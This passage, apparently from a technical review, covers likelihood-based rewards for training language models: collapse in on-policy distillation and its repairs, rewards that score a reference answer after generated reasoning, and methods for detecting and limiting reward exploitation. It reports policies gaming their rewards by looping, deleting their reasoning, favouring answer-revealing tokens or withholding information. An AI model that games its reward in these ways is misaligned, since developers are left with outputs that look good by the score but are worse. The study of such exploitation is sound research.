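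This is especially harmful when the token ends the answer. In one batch from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Zhang and colleagues found a reward of -22.5 on the student's end token. All positions share the same network, so training on one affects the others, and that one token accounted for 32% of the influence among 200 selected positions. If training suppresses the student's end token without teaching it to use the teacher's, the answers get longer and have more chances to fall into loops. The students that collapsed in Cui and Yu's experiments also started as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so this may have contributed to their collapse.

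*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports another sign that training stops short of the optimum, where the student would match its teacher. The next token was quite uncertain (an entropy of at least 1 nat) for 18.5% of the tokens in the teacher's answers, but for only 6.8% of those in the distilled student's answers.

In the most informative experiment, Cui and colleagues replaced Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a fine-tuned version of the same model, kept the same teacher and update rule, and found that the collapse never began. The student was the same size and credit was still immediate, so neither a small model nor immediate credit is enough on its own to cause the collapse. The student's initial outputs seem to matter most, although its limited capacity may determine how far training can go afterwards.

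### Repairs and their gains

Developers can keep the teacher and change which answers the student learns from. Cui and colleagues excluded from training every answer that reached the length limit. By the end this removed about 90% of the student's answers, yet the student recovered. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points with the 4B teacher, 0.5 with an 8B teacher and 2.6 with a 30B one. Starting from the fine-tuned student gave a gain of 6.2 points, but some of that must come from beginning with a better student.

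Another repair compares the teacher and student on several possible next tokens instead of only the one the student wrote. Fu and colleagues took the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities to sum to one over that set, and calculated the reverse KL over those tokens. This is called top-K matching. Without the rescaling, training collapsed quickly. Top-K matching improved on the ordinary method only when they also used top-p sampling, which stopped the student from sampling very improbable tokens. On AIME 2024, the ordinary method scored 20.4%, top-K matching alone 17.7%, and the two changes together 23.6%. Top-p sampling alone scored 21.6%, so roughly a third of the combined gain didn't need top-K matching.

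Other repairs limit the size of the penalties. Yu and colleagues found that the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient. For negative rewards they use

$$h(a) = 2\left(e^{a/2} - 1\right)$$

which never falls below -2. Wang and colleagues shrink rewards of either sign by replacing their size $|a|$ with $\log(1 + |a|)$. A reward of -22.5 becomes -2.0 with the first formula and -3.2 with the second, while a reward of -0.1 barely changes.

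Yu and colleagues apply their bounded penalty only to the 20% of tokens with the largest penalties. Even before they bounded the penalties, training on the most mismatched 20% of tokens raised accuracy from 6.9% to 14.6%, while training on the best-matched 60% raised it only to 7.2%. Selecting these tokens didn't stop the loops by itself, and average output length grew to nearly 30,000 tokens. The full method also trains the student towards the teacher's 16 most probable tokens wherever the student gives them too little probability, which brought the average length down to 7,294.

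The table gives the main results. The tests differ between studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Repair | Teacher | Student | Accuracy with ordinary distillation | Accuracy with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring answers at the length limit (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Fine-tuning the student first (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 10.2% | 16.4% |
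| Top-K matching with top-p sampling (Fu and colleagues) | OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| Bounded penalties on selected tokens (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 18.6% |
| The same, with direct training on the teacher's top tokens (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 20.3% |
| Logarithmic shrinking (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B after GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.1% | 30.4% |

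The gains are largest in teacher-student pairs that had collapsed. When Yu and colleagues applied their full method to a student that already resembled its teacher, accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 46.7%. Some of the gain attributed to top-K matching may also come from fixing the formatting problem, since leaving out the troublesome tokens had already brought the student with that problem to 40.7%.

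Several of these repairs reintroduce forward KL, the objective that maximum-likelihood training minimises. Fine-tuning the student first applies it before distillation, and training directly on the teacher's top tokens applies it during distillation. Zhang and colleagues switch to forward KL wherever the student assigns too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points on mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 on code. Jin and colleagues add it wherever the teacher is uncertain. With their method, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 points for the smallest of three students and by 5.1 for the largest.

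A developer may also need a different teacher. Wang and colleagues compared four teachers and measured whether correct answers earned a higher average reward per token than incorrect ones. With the best-performing teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, correct answers earned less. This teacher scored 65.4% and a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher scored 50.2%, but their students averaged 26.7% and 28.1% across seven tests. Limiting the penalties narrowed the difference between the students without reversing it. When the student was a chat-trained Qwen3-1.7B instead of the base model, it did better with the larger teacher on AIME 2024 and 2025, about the same on AIME 2026, and slightly worse on a fourth competition.

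## Scoring the reference answer after generated reasoning

In on-policy distillation, the student writes every token that the teacher scores, so it can get a good score by repeating text in a loop. Another design scores a fixed reference answer to each question. The policy writes its reasoning, a program inserts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and the reward depends on the probability the policy gives to the reference answer. Scoring takes one pass through the model and doesn't require sampling an answer or running a checker.

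The design prevents the failure in the worked example because it scores only the reference answer, so the policy can't raise its reward by producing an empty output or any other answer to which a model assigns high probability. But the policy still controls the reasoning, and any text that makes the reference more predictable will raise the reward, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In most versions the policy is also the scoring model, so the reward can rise just because training has made the reference more probable after any reasoning.

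Cheating is harder than it sounds because the policy isn't given the reference answer while it generates its reasoning. To state the answer, the policy has to work it out, guess it or have memorised it from an earlier pass through the data.

### Turning the probability into a reward

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y^\star$ the reference answer, with $|y^\star|$ tokens. The simplest reward, VeriFree, is the probability itself:

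$$R_{\text{prob}}(z) = \pi(y^\star \mid x, z)$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, show that the probability of the reference answer after reasoning $z$ equals the average reward the policy would get by sampling an answer after $z$ and earning 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Calculating this average directly makes training less noisy. The equivalence assumes that only one string is correct, so if the reference is "8/5", an answer of "1.6" earns nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes this as swapping the false positives of a model that judges answers for the false negatives of exact matching.

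RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(z) = \frac{1}{|y^\star|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|} \pi(y^\star_t \mid x, z, y^\star_{<t})$$

A third option is the log-probability, $R_{\log}(z) = \log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z)$. *NOVER* (2025) uses the closely related perplexity of the reference answer after the reasoning.

The choice matters most for long answers. Suppose a reference has 200 tokens, and one piece of reasoning gives each token a probability of 0.50 while a slightly better one gives each 0.51.

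| Reward | Tokens at 0.50 | Tokens at 0.51 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $6 \times 10^{-61}$ | $3 \times 10^{-59}$ | $3 \times 10^{-59}$ |
| Mean token probability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability | -138.6 | -134.7 | 4.0 |

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so a computer would round both probabilities to zero. Their log-probabilities differ by 4 nats.

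The last variant scores a group of attempts together. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call their algorithm JEPO. It samples $G$ pieces of reasoning for the same question and uses

$$R_{\text{group}}(z_1, \dots, z_G) = \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi(y^\star \mid x, z_i)$$

The group version takes the logarithm after averaging the attempts' probabilities. If four attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the average of their logarithms is -5.2, but the logarithm of their average is -1.5. The group version thus penalises failed attempts much less, as long as one succeeds. Each attempt's credit is the group's score minus the score of the other three alone. A failed attempt in this example gets -0.29, whereas under the plain log-probability reward it would get -2.27, which is its log-probability minus the average of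 the other three.

### The part of the gradient that is fine-tuning

The policy's parameters affect the average reward in two ways, by setting how often it writes each piece of reasoning and by setting how probable it finds the reference afterwards:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \, R_\theta(z)$$

The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(z) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(z)\big]$$

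The first term is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes high-scoring reasoning more common. For the log-probability reward, the second term is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$, which is the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the reasoning treated as part of the prompt. If the policy writes no reasoning, only the second term is left.

The fine-tuning term can teach the policy to ignore its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. The log-probability reward still trains the model to say "6" after that reasoning. The probability reward multiplies the fine-tuning term by $\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$, which is small after bad reasoning, so this example has little effect. But on a long answer, the same factor is close to zero even after good reasoning. For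 the same reason, weighting by the probability of a whole solution removed nearly all of the training signal in the dynamic fine-tuning experiments.

Fine-tuning helped more with long proofs than with short answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, Tang and colleagues got better results with a weight between 0 and 0.01 on the second term. They suspect a larger weight makes the model memorise the answer regardless of its reasoning. On long proofs they needed a weight of about 1. Without the term, a 70-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and its likelihood on new proofs levelled off at a worse value. They suggest that reasoning before a short answer contains the whole solution, while reasoning before a proof is usually an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof.

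### Synonyms and averaging

Multiplying probabilities also makes a reward sensitive to wording. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first probability were 0.05 instead, a difference that could arise because the policy favours a synonym, the product would be five times larger, while the mean would rise only from 0.54 to 0.55.

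They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward. Before training, the model's accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, was 41.4%. It rose to 55.4% with the mean and fell to 33.5% with the likelihood of the whole answer. Zhou and colleagues had kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens, which partly avoids this problem. When Yu and colleagues ran that method from its published code, accuracy reached 47.6%.

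They also compared rewards with human judgements of correctness on 50 general questions and 50 in mathematics, measuring the chance that a correct response scores above an incorrect one. On the general questions, a rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a model trained to check answers reached 0.69, while *Checking the Checkers* reports about 0.90 for mean token probability. This is good evidence that the reward can rank responses from a model that hasn't been trained on it, but the test can't show how well the ranking holds up under optimisation.

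Averaging token probabilities can understate an important error, because in a 20-token answer a single token can lower the mean by at most 0.05, even if it decides between "increases" and "decreases". The reward also still depends on one reference. *Checking the Checkers* notes that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and *DARL* (2026) modifies this kind of training to encourage answers that differ from the reference.

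### Short answers

With short answers, these rewards do about as well as a checker. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 61,000 questions from many subjects. Training with the reward raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked the answers during training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied. Zhou and colleagues also tried adding equivalent forms of each reference. This helped only slightly, but they tested it on mathematics, where answers have fewer paraphrases than in most subjects.

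Comparing figures between papers is risky because each paper uses its own data, prompts and graders. The most useful comparison is therefore by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who ran all the main variants in the same setting. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, with two datasets of short mathematical answers and two of long answers. For MATH, they had about 7,000 training problems and sampled 32 attempts at each. The binary reward checked for an exact match. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over two training runs. "Sampled" means the policy drew its answer tokens at random from its probabilities instead of decoding greedily.

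| Training | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Binary reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 44.2 |

Under greedy decoding, every likelihood variant matches the binary reward or beats it by at most 1.6 points. With only four attempts per problem, most of the variants fall slightly behind it for Llama, so it is safer to call the overall result a tie.

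When the policy samples its answers, the log-probability reward lowers scores by 7 to 11 points. The probability and log-probability rewards differ in the same way as GOLD-δ and maximum likelihood. If answer A is right in 60% of similar cases and B in the other 40%, only the log-probability reward teaches the policy to give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its sampled answers are then right 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), instead of the 60% it would get by always choosing A, as greedy decoding still does.

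The spread helps if the developer cares about calibration. After training on MATH, the perplexity of the reference answers under Llama was 2.2 with the log-probability reward, 7.1 with the probability reward and 13.9 with the binary reward. Fine-tuning without reasoning gave 2.6, so reasoning trained with the log-probability reward made the answers more predictable than fine-tuning alone did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that a model trained on log-probability may still give wrong answers, but not confidently.

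In the runs with four attempts per problem, JEPO and the log-probability reward performed similarly under greedy decoding, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity isn't justified. But JEPO scored 4 to 6 points higher on MATH when the policy sampled its answers. This fits with JEPO's tolerance of failed attempts, which makes it behave more like the probability reward.

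### Long proofs and vanishing reasoning

The rewards behaved very differently on NuminaProof, a set of about 50,000 theorems with written proofs. NuminaProof had no checker, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of held-out reference proofs. The table gives the results for Llama. The lengths include formatting tokens, so a length of 5 means no reasoning.

| Training | Log-probability per token | Reasoning length in tokens |
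|---|---|---|
| None | -1.287 | 474 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | -1.113 | 5 |
| Probability | -1.286 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | -1.116 | 9 |
| Log-probability | -1.112 | 9 |
| JEPO | -1.110 | 34 |

As expected, the policy learned nothing from the probability reward, since a 200-token proof at -1.287 nats per token has a probability of about $10^{-112}$. The other rewards did raise the likelihood of the proofs, but they also nearly eliminated the reasoning. With the log-probability reward, Qwen's reasoning on proofs shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and both models' reasoning shrank in the same way on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with long answers. This left the policy gradient almost nothing to train, so the method amounted to ordinary fine-tuning with more compute.

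On MATH, the reasoning also became shorter early in training with the log-probability reward, but there it recovered. To find the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems from the untrained Llama model. Among attempts at the same problem, longer reasoning tended to come with a lower log-probability for the reference, both on MATH and on proofs. Pooling the proof attempts across problems gave a slightly positive correlation instead, but training compares attempts at the same problem, so the within-problem correlation is the one that matters. With plain probabilities as the reward on MATH, that correlation was slightly positive and the reasoning didn't shrink.

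They then tried to stop the reasoning from disappearing. A stronger KL penalty did so, as did a penalty for every token below a minimum length, but both lowered the likelihood of the proofs. As a warm start before reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned the model to predict the proofs after its own reasoning, so that it was used to having reasoning before the proof. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the likelihood of the proofs still only matched that from fine-tuning.

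With JEPO, Tang and colleagues did outperform fine-tuning on proofs, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so learning to reason usefully before a proof may be possible but take a lot of compute.

### Exploitation or a correct response

The policy shortened its reasoning because the reference proofs were more predictable with less reasoning before them, and the reward measured only that predictability. This resembles reward exploitation, but it didn't depend on an error in the scorer. It is more useful to ask why reasoning should lower this score when it is supposed to help.

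Part of the answer lies in the reward's mathematics. Tang and colleagues give the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z)\right] = \log \pi(y^\star \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z \mid x, y^\star)\big)$$

where $\pi(y^\star \mid x)$ is the overall chance of producing the reference, averaged over all reasoning. The KL term measures how much the reference reveals about which reasoning came before it. It is zero when every piece of reasoning gives the reference the same probability. For a given overall chance, then, the log-probability reward is highest when the reasoning has no influence on the answer.

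Suppose a theorem has two equally good proofs, one by induction and one by contradiction, and the reference uses induction. A policy that starts writing immediately gives the reference's approach a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A policy that first reasons and settles on one approach, choosing each half the time, gives the reference's approach a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Its average loss is 2.31 nats, although both of its proofs are correct. JEPO with groups of four reduces the loss to 0.96 nats, which may be why JEPO kept slightly more reasoning.

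The argument can't explain everything, because rewarding the mean token probability, which has no logarithm, also eliminated the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally while it writes, so a separate reasoning stage adds little. A proof is also largely reasoning already. The warm-start experiment suggests that some of the initial loss came only from an unfamiliar format. The researchers also consider whether long reasoning is harder to train, but point out that length penalties should then have helped.

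It is unknown whether anything of value was lost, because neither group graded proofs written by the trained policies. The only measure of success is a rise in the likelihood of the reference, which does not distinguish a policy that stopped reasoning and wrote worse proofs from one that dropped useless preamble.

Yu and colleagues correct the reward by subtracting the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, and they replace negative results with zero. Empty reasoning then gets zero reward, so the policy can't gain by deleting its reasoning. Removing the correction lowered accuracy on TheoremQA by 2.7 points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues left it out of their version of the reward. The correction may not fix training on proofs, however, because if every attempt scores worse than no reasoning, they all get zero reward and the policy has nothing to learn from.

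### Credit for tokens that give the answer away

All of these rewards give one score to a whole piece of reasoning. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) starts from the log-probability reward and adds credit for individual tokens. It computes the probability of each reasoning token when the model is given both the question and the reference answer, and compares this with the token's probability under the original model, which is given only the question. Tokens that are more likely when the model is given the answer get more credit. This is a log-ratio reward applied to the reasoning.

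| Training | Mathematics and science, 7 tests | General knowledge, 4 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Binary reward | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| With token credit, no limits | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| With token credit and limits | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The plain log-probability reward again matches the binary reward on mathematics and does better on general questions. Token credit helped on both groups of tests only when Piao and Park limited its size and prevented it from reversing the sign of the overall reward. Without those limits, training became unstable. The gain on mathematics and science is less reliable than it looks because more than half of it comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%.

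The token that gains most when the model is given the answer is often the one that states it. Piao and Park acknowledge that their signal may favour "answer-revealing cues" over tokens that contribute to the solution. A policy could respond by stating a guess early and writing the rest of its reasoning to fit, although they don't report seeing this.

The same ambiguity affects the score for the whole text. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them. It penalises a rewritten question if the reference answer's perplexity drops too sharply, because this suggests that the rewrite gives the answer away. When a model is trained to reason, the same drop raises the reward. A full derivation and a bare statement of the answer both make the answer easy to predict, so perplexity can't distinguish them.

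Rewarding reasoning directly for its influence on the answer can also backfire. *CRoS* (2026) examines two rewards based on whether the final answer changes when some of the reasoning is deleted. Policies could earn these rewards by leaving useful information out of the reasoning, which made the answer closer to a guess and so more likely to change after a deletion. Under these two rewards, 27% and 30% of the reasoning texts explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under the paper's own reward.

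## Testing for exploitation and limiting it

Reward exploitation means that the reward rises during training while quality falls or stalls. Before training, a developer can test for it with fairly little compute by scoring deliberately bad texts and by checking whether outputs selected for high reward are better. During training, the developer needs a rule for when to stop and statistics that reveal a collapse.

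### Scoring deliberately bad texts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested automatic measures of quality by deliberately damaging good texts. A measure failed if the damaged texts scored at least as well on average as the originals. Some of the measures were likelihoods, including perplexity under GPT-2 (where lower is better) and the log-probability of a summary given its article.

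| Bad text | Measure | Good text | Bad text's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passage with its last four tokens repeated 30 times | Perplexity | 21.8 | 8.1 |
| Random string of the ten commonest four-word phrases | Perplexity | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Whole article copied in place of a summary | Log-probability per token | -1.38 | -0.37 |
| Whole article copied in place of a summary | Total log-probability | -83.0 | -166.3 |

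The likelihood measure scored the bad text higher in the first three rows. Using the total instead of the average corrects this for the copied article, but He and colleagues note that it would also favour summaries that are too short. A developer should therefore test the exact form of the reward that training will use.

For a likelihood reward, the developer can run the earlier check of empty, looped, copied and stock outputs on a few hundred inputs, and add references cut in half. It is best to compare scores separately for each input and count how often a bad text outscores the reference. An average can hide a bad text that does so, and a single such text is enough for a policy to exploit.

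### Why agreement on ordinary text proves little

A reward can match human judgements almost perfectly on ordinary text and still fail in training. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes and shows that reinforcement learning amplifies each one. The rewards in the paper came from human or simulated labels instead of likelihoods, but the same causes apply to likelihood rewards.

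One cause is noise in the data. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids, using a million examples. They labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only training grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 they tried. A policy trained on the classifier's scores soon ended about 85% of its grids with 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. Maximum-likelihood training on the examples labelled valid had produced 74.7% valid grids. A few blank references could damage a likelihood reward in a similar way.

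Another cause is spurious correlation, where some feature accompanies quality in the data without causing it. In one set of translations, expert annotators marked 98.3% of the ellipses as free of errors. A policy trained on a reward learned from these annotations put ellipses in more than three-quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before training.

The remaining cause is covariate shift, in which the policy writes text unlike anything in the reward's training data. One reward for faithful summaries was trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens, but over 90% of the summaries from the policy trained with it had two tokens or fewer. A likelihood reward has the same problem after any prefix that people never write.

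Ordinary text can also fail to reveal differences between fitted models. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter. On random pairs of real sentences, nine language models predicted the answers about equally well. The researchers then replaced words in real sentences one at a time, lowering a sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as high under another. People usually preferred the original sentence, so each of the nine models did worse than chance on the pairs where it rated the altered sentence at least as probable. In a comparison of two synthetic sentences, GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher log-probability (-40) than "You can reach his stories on an instant"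 (-65), but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

The search was designed to find failures, so this result shows that they exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. The models are also old. But the method suits a likelihood reward, because a developer can fit two models to the same references, search for texts on which they disagree, and have people judge those texts. This won't reveal faults that both models learned from the references.

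### Increasing the optimisation gradually

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, as Huang and colleagues did with up to 50 responses to mathematics problems. Raising n optimises the reward harder without any training, and the developer can check at each value of n whether an independent measure of quality also rises.

In the worked example, best-of-n returns the empty output whenever at least one of the n samples is empty, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. It returns one of the miscellaneous bad outputs only if all n samples are of that kind, which happens with probability $0.04^n$. The probability of a good output is therefore $0.99^n - 0.04^n$.

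| n | Good answers | Empty output | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 1.0% | -7.21 |
| 2 | 97.9% | 2.0% | -6.92 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | -6.73 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% | -5.47 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% | -4.61 |

A developer who stopped at n = 2 would conclude that the reward works. The failure is easy to miss even at n = 10, because with 100 rated outputs at each setting, the drop from 97.9% to 90.4% is only a little over two standard errors.

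Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general formula. Rank a model's outputs by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average quality at rank $u$. The average quality under best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

As n grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% has little effect until n approaches 100, as with the empty output.

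The developer doesn't need a new experiment for each n. Gui and colleagues show that one pool of $K$ outputs gives an estimate for every n up to $K$:

$$\hat V(n) = \sum_{j=n}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\; r_{(j)}$$

Here $r_{(j)}$ is the quality of the output with the $j$-th lowest reward. The pool provides no evidence for $n$ larger than the pool size, so a rising curve may not continue beyond that point.

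They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by reward were worse than average. With one of those reward models, the accuracy of the selected responses peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start. Ordinary ranking accuracy, meaning how often a reward ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, still predicted where a cap on n would help almost as well as the top-ranked responses did. It was measured on the policies' own responses to the task, which makes it more informative than agreement on text from elsewhere. But in one of their simulations, a reward with a ranking accuracy of 0.828 still failed.

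A fall in quality isn't always a reason to stop increasing n, because quality can rise again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once. This is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove only that quality changes direction no more often than $Q$ does, and $Q$ can change direction several times. Suppose one good answer in the worked example had a probability of 2%, higher than that of the empty output, and the other good answers shared 93%. The share of good outputs would then rise from 95.0% at n = 1 to 97.9% at n = 2, fall to 85.0% at n = 40 and rise to 98.5% at n = 200.

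Best-of-n also can't apply as much optimisation pressure as training. By the formula above, the KL divergence of its outputs from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats at n = 100. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per input, while a policy in training can move that far gradually.

### What to watch during training

The reward often looks good while the outputs collapse, as it did when student models learned to loop during on-policy distillation. The developer should therefore track length, repetition, diversity and truncation, and take the normal range for each from the reference outputs.

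Outputs can become too short or too long, as the two-token summaries and the looping students show. Pang and colleagues measured repetition by counting repeated three-token sequences. They trained a translation policy on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and examined its translations of long sentences. Translations with more than 40% repetition had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%, so only the separate count could reveal the repetition. Human translations of the same sentences had 12% repetition.

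To measure diversity, the developer can sample several outputs per input and count how many differ. Some loss of diversity is normal, since a plain likelihood reward has a single best output for each input. Truncated outputs include those that reach the length limit and those that stop mid-sentence. Comparing word frequencies with those in the references is also useful, because a sharp rise in ellipses would barely change the other statistics.

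The average reward of held-out references is another warning level. In the worked example it is -6.96, which the policy can exceed only by returning the empty output. Best-of-n passes this level between n = 1 and n = 2, close to where quality peaks. On mathematics, where some sharpening is useful, a policy may exceed the references' average without harm, so crossing it is a reason to read the outputs but doesn't prove exploitation.

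### When to stop

The best evidence for early stopping comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward learned from preferences. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the resulting outputs with those of the fine-tuned model from which training started. The table gives length-adjusted win rates.

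| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with no remedy | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping extreme rewards | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid of the reward relative to a reference response | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The policy trained without a remedy had a best checkpoint as good as any other policy's, but it was useless by the end of training. The successful remedies gave the developer more time to stop training but did not improve the best checkpoint. When Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained for two epochs instead of one, only the sigmoid method still worked. They saw no exploitation with GRPO, so the choice of algorithm matters too. The same judge chose the checkpoints and scored them, so a flaw in its judgments could have gone undetected.

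The sigmoid method is easy to apply to a likelihood reward, where it simplifies to

$$\sigma\big(\log p_{\text{MLE}}(y) - \log p_{\text{MLE}}(y_{\text{ref}})\big) = \frac{p_{\text{MLE}}(y)}{p_{\text{MLE}}(y) + p_{\text{MLE}}(y_{\text{ref}})}$$

In the worked example, a good answer would earn 0.5 and the empty output 0.91. The ceiling limits how much the policy gains from exploitation, but it doesn't change the ranking or the best policy.

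Soft best-of-n also limits optimisation, by picking among the n outputs at random, with higher probabilities for higher rewards. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of outputs with known true quality to choose how strongly to favour high rewards. In one test they reversed the reward's ranking in the top 5% of scores, and soft selection then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of 50 or more. For robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls soft selection a modest mitigation, because no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of error.

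Early stopping is only as reliable as the measure the developer uses to choose a checkpoint. If that measure is sound, the chosen checkpoint is about as good as the best one tested, and the developer can always return to the starting model.

### What a KL limit guarantees

Many developers penalise the policy for its KL divergence from the starting model, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits this penalty. As in Sequence Tutor, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is the starting model's distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior and the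 reward as evidence. If the fitted model is both the starting model and the source of the reward, the evidence repeats the prior, including its errors.

A fixed limit on the KL divergence has the same weakness. For each of several limits, the table shows the policy with the highest likelihood reward in the worked example.

| Limit on KL from the fitted model (nats per output) | Good answers | Empty output |
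|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 97.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 4.61 | 0% | 100% |

A limit does guarantee something about very rare outputs. If the fitted model gives an output probability $p$ and the KL is at most $k$, the policy can produce that output with probability at most

$$\frac{k + \log 2}{\log(1/p)}$$

With a limit of 1 nat, this is 37% for the empty output but only 1.5% for an output with a probability of $10^{-50}$. A KL limit is therefore much better at excluding strange text than short or repetitive text that already has fairly high probability under fitted models. Pang and colleagues make a similar point about short and repetitive outputs, and their translation policy became more repetitive even with a large KL penalty. However, Fu, Zhao and colleagues, whose reward was not a likelihood, got higher win rates by raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

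### The objection to relying on an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL limit can fail even if the fitted model ideally imitates people who would be safe to copy. Fitting keeps the divergence of people from the model small, and the limit does the same for the divergence of the policy from the model. Even when both are small, the divergence of the policy from people can be infinite.

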